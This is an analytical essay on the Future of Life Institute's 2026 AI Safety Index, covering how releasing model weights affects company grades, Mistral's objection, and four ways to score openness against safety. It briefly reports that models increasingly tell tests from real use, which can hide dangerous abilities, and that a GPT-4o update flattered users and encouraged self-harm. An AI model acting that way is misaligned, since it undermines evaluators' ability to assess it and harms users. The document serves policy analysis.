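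An A is worth 4.0 points, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0, and a plus or minus shifts the value by about 0.3. The published letter grades appear to be rounded down. For example, Anthropic scored 2.66 and received a C+ (2.3), though its score is closer to a B- (2.7).

| Company | Overall score | Grade | Weights of leading model | Current Harms | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Withheld | B- | Yes |
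| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Withheld | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Withheld | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Withheld | D- | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | Released | C- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | Withheld | C- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | Withheld | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | Released | D- | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Released | F | No |

Meta's entry describes Muse Spark as it stood in June, four months before Meta released Muse Spark Open.

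The three companies that released their leading models' weights average 0.56, and the other six average 1.63. A penalty for openness could explain this gap of more than a full letter grade, but so could the three companies having done less safety work. The rankings split more cleanly by whether a company answered the survey than by whether it released weights. All five companies that answered rank above all four that did not, and Z.ai, the only one of the three open-weight companies that answered, scored the highest of the three.

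A company that ignores the survey loses credit under Information Sharing, where taking part is an indicator, and leaves reviewers with less evidence about it. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can be hard to tell poor transparency from poor safety practice. A low grade may therefore partly measure how little a company discloses.

### The fine-tuning indicator

The indicator that counts against released weights is "Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning", in the Current Harms domain. It distinguishes hosted fine-tuning from changes made by people who have the full weights. In hosted fine-tuning, the model stays on the company's platform, where the main safety filters keep working. People with the full weights can change the model themselves and may disable every protection, unless the developer has built in tamper-resistant controls. FLI reasons that malicious users could remove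 the safeguards and create uncensored or harmful versions.

The indicator has no points scale of its own, so FLI writes a short entry for each company and the reviewers decide how much it counts. FLI's July 2025 and December 2025 grading sheets and its 2026 edition use nearly the same wording. The entry begins "Frontier model weights protected" if a company keeps its leading model private. Otherwise, FLI notes that the company has published the weights and that there are no tamper-resistant safeguards.

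| Edition | "Protected" | Released |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI | DeepSeek, Meta, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) |
| December 2025 | Alibaba, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI | DeepSeek, Meta, Z.ai |
| July 2026 | Alibaba, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI | DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai |

"Withheld" would describe the same fact more neutrally than "protected". None of the companies that released weights had the tamper-resistant controls that could have earned them a better entry. Mistral is therefore right that releasing weights makes a company look worse on this indicator.

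In these entries, "frontier" is also relative to each company's own models. Mistral's entry lists its frontier models as released. OpenAI's lists its frontier weights as protected and gpt-oss separately, as a released non-frontier model. If two companies published equally capable models but one also kept a stronger model private, that company's entry would begin with "protected" and the other's with "fully released". People could still do the same damage with either set of public weights.

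FLI's wording was inconsistent in 2026. In December 2025, FLI noted the lack of tamper-resistant safeguards in its entries for gpt-oss and Google's Gemma. In 2026 it dropped that remark for these two families but kept it for Llama, Grok 1 and Qwen. A reviewer might wrongly conclude from this that gpt-oss is harder to strip of its safeguards than Llama, but the sheet contains no evidence that OpenAI or Google had added tamper-resistant ones.

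The links for DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5 lead to the pages of older models, and the one for Mistral Large 3 leads to a Google search. The companies did release the weights of all three models, so the entries are not wrong, but the bad links make them harder to check.

In its entry for Meta, FLI also calls the Llama family "open-source models", despite Llama's use restrictions. No indicator covers a model's licence, so the label probably did not affect Meta's grade.

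### Where the index gives credit for releasing weights

Released weights count as an advantage on two other indicators. One of them, User Privacy, is also part of Current Harms and covers whether a company trains on users' conversations by default and whether users can run its leading model privately. A hospital that runs DeepSeek V4 on its own servers does not have to send patients' details to DeepSeek. The same release therefore helps a company on one indicator and hurts it on another in the same domain, and the two effects might have cancelled out for a reviewer who treated the indicators as equally important.

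Mistral may not have received this credit. The row on private hosting has only eight entries for nine companies, and if they are in the same order as the companies, Mistral has no entry. The row also lists "Yes" for Meta, which contradicts the fine-tuning entry that describes Muse Spark's weights as protected. If reviewers relied on this row, they may have credited Meta for weights it had not released and overlooked Mistral's released weights.

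The other favourable indicator, Supporting External Safety Research, comes under Existential Safety and covers mentoring, grants and unusually deep access to models. FLI writes that open-weight releases from Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral give researchers "de facto deep access". It also credits DeepSeek for publishing intermediate checkpoints. Reviewers evidently did not think this made up for the lack of a safety strategy, since all four companies got an F in the domain, as did Meta and xAI.

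No indicator gives credit for publishing the training data or training code of a general model. An indicator under Existential Safety counts research on extreme risks, including any code, data or weights published with it. FLI found 46 such publications from Anthropic, 4 from Alibaba and none from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Under this scheme, a company that fully met the OSAID would have little more for reviewers to credit than one that released only its weights.

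Openness could also count against a company in the Safety Frameworks domain. FLI's definition of good risk treatment includes controlling access to models, which nobody can do once the weights are public. But a framework can set rules for a public release. Under Meta's framework, safeguards for an open-weight release should withstand attackers who retrain the model. Meta got a C- in this domain, the fourth-best grade.

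### Mistral's objection

In its complaint in Axios's *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral argued that because its models are "open weight", businesses can decide how to fine-tune and deploy them and can add the safety controls they need. It also warned against letting a handful of companies decide in private what is safe for everyone, and presented open models as a check on that power because outsiders can examine them. The phrase "open-source efforts" comes from Axios's summary; Mistral's statement used the more accurate "open weight".

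The objection is partly right. The fine-tuning indicator counts against released weights, and the sheet appears to omit Mistral's credit for private hosting. The index also grades only what the developer does, so it does not count controls that a bank or hospital adds later. But those controls do not restrain a person who downloads the model to misuse it.

As an explanation of Mistral's last place, the objection is much weaker. Most of the evidence against Mistral has nothing to do with its weights:

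- FLI found no mention of dangerous-capability tests for Mistral Large 3 in any of the five risk areas it checked, which include biological weapons and cyberattacks.
- Mistral had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments made at the 2024 Seoul summit, but had not published a safety framework of its own.
- It had no public plan for monitoring its models inside the company, no public bug bounty programme and no published whistleblowing policy.
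- It did not answer the survey, in which it could have described any unpublished work.

The Future of Life Institute recommends that Mistral publish a framework and governance structure, engage seriously with existential safety and improve its benchmark results. Mistral could have done all of this and still released its weights. The institute does not ask Mistral, DeepSeek or Z.ai to stop releasing weights.

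The safety benchmarks are a useful test of the objection because they measure how a model behaves before anyone has removed its safeguards. FLI used four. HELM Safety combines five tests on subjects including jailbreaks and social bias. AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses requests that break regulations or company policies. TrustLLM covers truthfulness, privacy, fairness and similar qualities. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) benchmark averages six tests of misuse, honesty and harmful behaviour, and a lower score is better.

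| Model | Weights | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | CAIS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 (Z.ai) | Released | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Released | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Released | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 Max (Alibaba) | Withheld | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | Withheld | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 |

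Mistral Large 3 had the worst result on all four, including among the models that are not in this table. On AIR-Bench it scored 0.40, and the next-lowest models scored 0.77. Mistral could reply that it expects customers to add their own controls, so a test of the bare model is unfair. But businesses can adapt GLM 5.1 in the same way, and it had the best AIR-Bench score of the eight models tested, slightly ahead of GPT-5.5. (Muse Spark had no results.)

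Other companies' grades also suggest that releasing weights did not carry a large penalty. xAI kept its leading model's weights private and still got an F in Current Harms, after reports that Grok had produced sexualised images of real people, including children. Z.ai released its weights and got a C- in that domain, better than Meta and xAI. Z.ai could not have averaged 1.7 or more if reviewers had generally treated released weights as disqualifying.

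The closest comparison is between Z.ai and Alibaba. Each company leads on two of the four benchmarks, and both got a C- in Current Harms, although only Z.ai released the weights of its leading model. A C- covers scores from 1.7 up to 2.0, so their domain scores differ by less than 0.3, which adds less than 0.05 to the gap between their overall scores. However, the two companies have different records on incidents and alleged military ties, so this comparison alone cannot isolate the effect of releasing weights.

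Meta's fourth place is weaker evidence than it looks, because FLI graded Meta on the closed Muse Spark, not on Llama. In December 2025, when FLI treated Llama 4 as Meta's leading model, Meta came sixth of eight with a D. A critic could see its later rise as a reward for closing its best model. By the time of that rise, however, Meta had also published a more detailed safety framework, which FLI praised. Meta's Current Harms grade was still a D-.

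In the December index, DeepSeek, Meta and Z.ai, which had all released the weights of their leading models, each got a D overall. xAI and Alibaba had not released theirs, and got a D and a D- respectively. DeepSeek later fell to an F and Z.ai to a D-, although their entries on the fine-tuning indicator had not changed in substance.

Axios adds that FLI has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several reviewers have serious concerns about advanced AI. Such reviewers may be more willing to mark companies down for releasing weights. They also graded companies with closed models harshly, and none of those companies got more than a C+.

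### How much the indicator could change a score

The overall score is the average of six domains, so a change in one domain's score changes the overall score by only a sixth as much. The effect would be largest if the fine-tuning indicator were the only reason for Mistral's F in Current Harms. Raising that grade to an A would add at most 4.0 points to the domain score and 4.0 ÷ 6, or about 0.67, to the overall score. Mistral would then score about 1.00, on the border between a D- and a D. It would pass Alibaba, Z.ai and xAI but remain well behind Meta, at 1.32.

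Even this is too generous, since it ignores Mistral's benchmark results and everything else in the domain. If a reviewer weighted all nine indicators equally, this indicator would make up 1/9 of the domain score and 1/54 of the overall score. Going from no credit to full credit on it would add 4.0 ÷ 54, or about 0.07.

The next table shows both calculations for the three companies that released their leading models. The last column averages the five domains other than Current Harms. It gives ranges because FLI publishes domain results only as letter grades.

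| Company | Published score | Full credit on the indicator, equal weights | An A in all of Current Harms | Current Harms left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.95 | At most 1.26 | 0.66–0.72 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.54 | At most 1.02 | 0.36–0.42 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.40 | At most 1.00 | 0.26–0.40 |

With equal weights, no company's letter grade or rank would change. Even if Meta, Z.ai and DeepSeek each got an A in Current Harms, Meta would stay fourth. Including Current Harms raised the scores of Z.ai and DeepSeek, because both did better in it than in the other domains on average, even though this domain contains the indicator and might have been expected to lower all three companies' scores.

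Mistral would need about 2.2 more points in this domain to reach a D- overall without gaining points in any other. Its domain score would then roughly match or exceed those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which is hard to reconcile with its benchmark results, the worst of any model tested.

### What the published grades leave open

The size of the effect is unknown because FLI keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential and does not publish how heavily each reviewer counted each indicator. One reviewer may have ignored the fine-tuning entry while another treated it as the most important fact in the domain. FLI's summary of the reviewers' comments on Current Harms covers benchmarks, lawsuits, child safety and military contracts, but not released weights. That suggests the issue was not prominent, though the summary may not include every reason behind a grade.

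The 0.67 limit also applies only to Current Harms. A reviewer who considers releasing weights irresponsible could have lowered Mistral's grades in Safety Frameworks or Existential Safety too, where FLI's evidence mentions access to models. Mistral's lack of a framework and strategy is enough to explain its Fs in those domains, but the published grades cannot rule out an additional penalty for releasing weights.

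FLI could answer much of Mistral's complaint without identifying any reviewer. It could publish the numerical domain scores and ask the panel to grade Current Harms again without the fine-tuning entry. The difference between the two sets of grades would show how much the panel deducted for released weights on that indicator.

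## Whether releasing more components should raise or lower a safety score

Raters would still disagree about whether to deduct points for released weights even if FLI showed how much its reviewers deducted. Some would add points instead, because outsiders can examine a model better when they have more of it. Whether a release should raise or lower the score depends on the component, since some components mainly help people check a model, while others also help people misuse it.

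### What each component adds to scrutiny and to misuse

Nobody can recall a file that others have copied, so the last column of the table describes how far a developer can limit the damage.

| Component | What outsiders can check | What it gives a misuser | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model's behaviour and inner workings | A working model outside the developer's control | Hosts can slow the spread but not stop it |
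| Training data | Sources, harmful content, effects of filtering | Little, unless it collects dangerous or private material | Hosts can withdraw it, but copies remain |
| Training code | How the developer trained the model, including for safety | Little without data and great computing power | Loses value as methods change |
| Evaluation code and results | The developer's claims about ability and safety | Little, though they may reveal test questions | The developer can write new tests |
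| Documentation | What the developer did, tested and left undone | Little, unless it details weak points in safeguards | The developer can correct it and change the safeguards |

Researchers have studied the hazards of releasing weights far more than the hazards of releasing other components. No known study has measured how much releasing training code, evaluation results or documentation on its own adds to misuse, so the entries for those components are based on reasoning.

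Of all the components a developer can release, weights are the most useful both to safety researchers and to people who want to misuse the model. Some safety research is impossible without them, including part of the work of the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. Thinking Machines, an American company that released the open-weight model Inkling in July 2026, says in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that researchers needed to study open weights directly to learn how shallow models' trained refusals are. Closed developers that train refusals in a similar way can learn from that finding too. Fixed weights also let a second team repeat an experiment on exactly the same model, whereas a company can change a hosted model without telling anyone, as *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) points out.

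Releasing a model's weights is hazardous because the developer loses control over who can use the model. Monitoring, automatic screening of requests and bans on abusive users all depend on that control, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). People who have the weights can also remove the model's built-in safeguards, often quickly and cheaply, whatever use restrictions the licence contains.

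How much this matters depends on what the model can do. AISI tested two leading open-weight models on cyberattack skills. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released less than seven months before it. The simulated network had no active defenders, and AISI considers this result weaker evidence than the short tasks. In AISI's 2025 tests, open models had trailed closed ones by six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that researchers more recently used GLM 5.3 to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update.

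A developer that releases a model's weights gives up the ability to roll the model back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside testers found OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done that for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. Hosting sites can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues think this would hinder many casual misusers, but a determined misuser can find another copy.

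Releasing training data also lets researchers test how filtering the data and retraining changes a model. AISI, EleutherAI and the University of Oxford removed harmful material from a model's training data. This can be more than ten times as effective against harmful modification as defences added after training, according to AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025). The researchers could make that comparison only because they controlled the data. Someone who has a model's weights but not its training data cannot run this kind of experiment.

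Most of a web dataset was already public, so releasing it gives someone planning misuse little new. The exception is a collection of the dangerous documents a developer filtered out. Thinking Machines suspects that much dangerous knowledge in biology comes from particular documents, not from general reasoning. Casper and colleagues report that a model trained without such documents could still answer questions about biological threats when researchers supplied the relevant text. A developer can avoid handing over that text by publishing the data it kept and describing the rest in general terms. Private information is a harder problem, because people cannot get back copies of their records once a dataset is published.

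Training code helps outsiders check a developer's account of its safety training, but most misusers would gain little from it. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and the code does not reduce the need for computing power unless it contains a more efficient method. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) treats weights as the more pressing concern because they are the product of that expensive process and people can adapt them directly. A rival company or a government with its own data centres could use the code, which might speed up AI development but would not help a fraudster misuse the model in question.

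Safety raters most need evaluation code and results, but developers of open-weight models seldom publish them for evaluations suited to the risks of open weights. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four practices for such evaluations and looked for them in 37 model families released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing deliberately modified versions before release. Thinking Machines has since reported such tests for Inkling.

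Published test questions can end up in the training data of later models and inflate their scores, and a published result that shows unusual skill in a dangerous field may attract people who want to misuse the model. A developer can reduce both risks by writing new questions and sharing the most sensitive details only with auditors.

The research on filtered data also shows the value of documentation. Filtering reduced dangerous biological knowledge in some experiments, but OpenAI found one version ineffective for gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues cannot easily explain the difference, because model cards often omit how much data a developer filtered or how much computing power the filtering took. Developers could publish both figures at almost no risk, but they have good reason to withhold a precise account of what a safety filter fails to catch.

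A model with thin documentation may still have been tested extensively. Willison (2026) found Inkling's model card much shorter than he expected from an American developer, and its training-data document almost empty. Yet Thinking Machines describes extensive safety tests of the model, including early access for four outside organisations.

### Three positions on openness and safety

Supporters of release argue that it improves safety by allowing scrutiny and spreading power. NVIDIA and more than a hundred other organisations founded the Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026 to promote open tools for cyber defence. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* describes a break-in at Hugging Face during which closed AI tools blocked the company's forensic work because they could not tell attackers from defenders. Staff instead ran GLM 5.2 on their own machines and used it to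 analyse more than 17,000 actions and contain the intrusion.

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting of more than 45 experts convened by Mozilla and Columbia University. It argues more broadly that openness can improve safety because independent researchers can examine models, local developers can build their own protections, and people from more cultures can take part in oversight. It also acknowledges that defences for AI agents remain weak. The Open Source Initiative took a similar view in a letter to the US government, *OSI’s responds to NTIA on widely available AI models* (2024), but conceded an "ongoing tension" between being open and being safe.

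Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

The Hugging Face case is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model that no supplier can block, but weaker evidence that everyone should have one. A closed developer could give vetted defenders access with fewer filters, much as Anthropic gave a small group of organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could prepare their defences. The company would still decide who counts as a defender, which is what Seger's argument is about. But her argument concerns who controls AI in general, and a safety score for one model is an awkward place to reward openness on those grounds. NVIDIA also has a commercial interest, since it sells the processors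 that many people use to run open models.

Others argue that releasing the weights of a capable model lowers safety. AISI says that releasing models with dangerous abilities creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". It values the months when only closed models have a new ability, because defenders can use that time to fix their systems. According to *Media Monitor*, Anthropic argued in September that GLM-5.3 posed a major cyberattack risk because anyone could download and modify it. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, calls each new open-weight model an "uncontrolled experiment on the public" unless safeguards, society's defences and release standards improve substantially.

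One reply is that withholding a model achieves little if others of equal ability are already available. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese and wants the United States to develop safer ones. The underlying idea is *marginal risk*, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already make possible. To assess it, Thinking Machines compared Inkling, and a version modified to comply with harmful requests, with existing open-weight models. It concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk. The weakness of this test is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of small, individually acceptable increases in risk can add up to a large one.

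Others hold that the answer depends on the model's capability. Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, writes in *Our position on open-weights models* that open-weight models without dangerous abilities are a public good and that his company has never advocated a ban. Thinking Machines proposes choosing the most open option that the evidence supports at each stage. Z.ai, which releases the weights of its leading models, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, co-wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which reserves strict treatment for models near the frontier. Bengio and colleagues also limit their favourable remarks to models not capable enough to be dangerous.

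This position fits the evidence on weights best, because the same loss of control matters far more for a model that can carry out a cyberattack than for one that cannot. Companies with opposite commercial interests also support it. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while Z.ai and Thinking Machines release weights. They can still disagree about a particular model. Z.ai first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3, then widened access through an API, and published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. Anthropic still considered the result a major risk. Agreeing on the principle therefore settles little until people also agree on how much capability is too much.

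### Four scoring rules and a worked example

A rater could turn these positions into a score in at least four ways:

- *Component points*: add points for every component the developer releases.
- *Weights penalty*: subtract points whenever the weights are public.
- *Separate scores*: report openness beside the safety score and leave the safety score unchanged.
- *Threshold penalty*: subtract points for public weights only if the model's capability exceeds a set level.

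This example uses invented numbers and three imaginary models. Each model starts with a score out of 100 for safety practice, which covers the developer's tests, safeguards and risk management but not its decision about release.

The *weights-only model* is at the frontier and above the capability threshold. Its developer publishes only the weights but shows the rater thorough test reports in confidence, and gets 70 for safety practice. The *small open model* is far below the threshold. Its developer, a university group, releases all five components and gets 60 because it could afford fewer tests. The *closed model* is also at the frontier. Its developer keeps the weights private but publishes a detailed system card, and gets 65.

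Each component is worth 4 points, and the penalty for public weights is 15. The weights-only model earns 4 component points, and the small open model earns 20. The closed model earns 6, with 4 for documentation and 2 for evaluation results published without the code.

| Rule | Weights-only model | Small open model | Closed model | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component points | 70 + 4 = 74 | 60 + 20 = 80 | 65 + 6 = 71 | Small open, weights-only, closed |
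| Weights penalty | 70 − 15 = 55 | 60 − 15 = 45 | 65 | Closed, weights-only, small open |
| Separate scores | Safety 70, openness 4 of 20 | Safety 60, openness 20 of 20 | Safety 65, openness 6 of 20 | On safety: weights-only, closed, small open |
| Threshold penalty | 70 − 15 = 55 | 60 | 65 | Closed, small open, weights-only |

The models rank differently under each rule, although the developers' conduct is the same in every row. The small open model ranks first under component points and last under the weights penalty. The weights-only model ranks first on safety when the rater reports openness separately, but last under the threshold penalty.

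The closed model also gets more component points than the weights-only model. A count that includes documents partly measures transparency, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index showed that whether a company releases its weights is a poor predictor of how much else it discloses. A rater who wants to know what people can download should count documents separately.

The order also depends on the size of the adjustments. If each component were worth 2 points, the weights-only model would stay ahead of the small open one, at 72 to 70. Under the threshold penalty, a deduction of less than 5 points would leave the weights-only model in first place, and only a deduction of more than 10 would put it last. No experiment can determine whether the deduction for public weights should be 4 points or 15, so the rater has to choose a value and should publish it to let readers try others.

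### Objections to the rules

Awarding safety points for each component released assumes that people will use what a developer releases, and that their use will make the model safer. Paris and Rismani (2025), in *When Openness Fails*, dispute this assumption. They imagine an organisation that releases the weights, code and data of a model for a minority dialect, hoping that speakers of the dialect will adapt it. The speakers may lack the computing power or money to do so, or may not know they are allowed to. The release would get full marks on a checklist and still fail at its purpose. Releasing a model for scrutiny can fail in the same way if no researcher has time to examine it. A worse problem for a safety score is that the developer of a dangerous model gets extra safety points for publishing its weights.

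A defender of the rule could limit the points to components that let outsiders check a claim about safety, such as evaluation code, results and documentation. In the example, the closed model would then score 71, the weights-only model 70 and the small open model 68. That rule is better, but the rater has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. The published tests should not earn points as a component if they already raised the score for safety practice.

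The weights penalty is the same for a model that runs on a laptop and can barely write a program as for one that can break into a company's network. The university group in the example loses 15 points for releasing something that adds almost nothing to what a misuser can already get. Mistral's objection to FLI's index would be much stronger against this rule. The penalty also gives an open-weight developer no reason to test more carefully, because the deduction doesn't depend on the test results.

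Rewarding a company for withholding its weights also assumes that the weights are secure. Bengio and colleagues point out that thieves could remove a stolen model's safeguards, and that a theft would bypass the precautions a developer might take before a deliberate release. They knew of no publicly confirmed theft up to December 2025, but some developers had made no public commitments on security. A rater who gives credit for keeping weights private should also check how well the company guards them.

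The best defence of a flat penalty is that anyone can check it. A rater can see in a minute whether weights are public, whereas judging capability depends on tests the developer may have designed and run. Users also keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release, and Casper and colleagues write that researchers do not yet understand well how much this can increase the capabilities of open-weight models. Both points justify caution about a model close to dangerous capabilities, but not marking down a small research model that is years behind the frontier.

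Separate scores show how the three models differ, but they leave a real hazard out of the safety score. In the example, the weights-only model gets the highest safety score even though anyone can use its dangerous abilities without supervision. A buyer who looks only at that score would not learn that the developer had given up monitoring, screening and the option of withdrawing the model.

A rater can fix this while keeping the two scores separate. The rater would base the openness score on which components people can obtain, and the safety score on the decision to release them. For the safety score, the rater could consider whether the developer tested a modified version, widened access in stages and had good reason to consider the remaining risk acceptable. With separate scores and the threshold penalty, the weights-only model would get 55 for safety and 4 of 20 for openness, the small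 open model 60 and 20, and the closed model 65 and 6. A reader could then see that the small open model is the easiest to study and that its developer has done less safety work than the closed model's.

The threshold penalty depends on a threshold that nobody has set. Özcan and colleagues observe that developers use their own judgement to decide what to release, without shared standards. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), official bodies in Britain and the United States have recognised withholding frontier weights as one of the strongest safeguards, but there is no clear procedure for deciding when to do so.

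*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* is the closest thing to a published model for the rule, and it sorts models into three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even if someone modifies the model, and the developer can release the weights in full. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts access or widens it in stages. In the red zone, it suspends the release. Concordia AI and Z.ai argue that a given ability should count as dangerous at a lower level in an open-weight model than in a hosted one, because more people can modify it and nobody can monitor them all. They also consider who could realistically misuse the model and how well society could withstand the harm. But they recommend an overall judgement and give no numbers for combining these factors, so two raters could put the same model in different zones. Z.ai also has an obvious interest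 in where the boundaries between zones are set.

Tying a penalty to a model's distance from the frontier would be a mistake, because the frontier keeps moving. The framework recommends lighter measures for models well below the frontier, which is a sensible way to direct effort but a poor basis for a penalty. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. If a rater penalised only models within two months of the frontier, the typical leading open-weight model would escape the penalty, however capable it became.

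The rater should therefore define the threshold by what a model can do, such as completing a realistic attack on a company network without human help. Progress at other companies would then not change the threshold. The rater could still change it if defences improved, but would have to explain why. The rater could also use the zones to avoid a sudden drop in score at the threshold, applying no deduction in the green zone, half the deduction in the yellow and the full deduction in the red.

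Uncertain measurements are still a serious problem. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a test may miss a dangerous ability. A rater can respond by requiring evidence on the modified model and applying the deduction to any model near the threshold if its developer provides none. This gives developers a reason to publish the tests that Paskov and colleagues found missing from most releases. A rater who sets the threshold in the wrong place can also correct the score later, unlike a developer, who cannot take back released weights.
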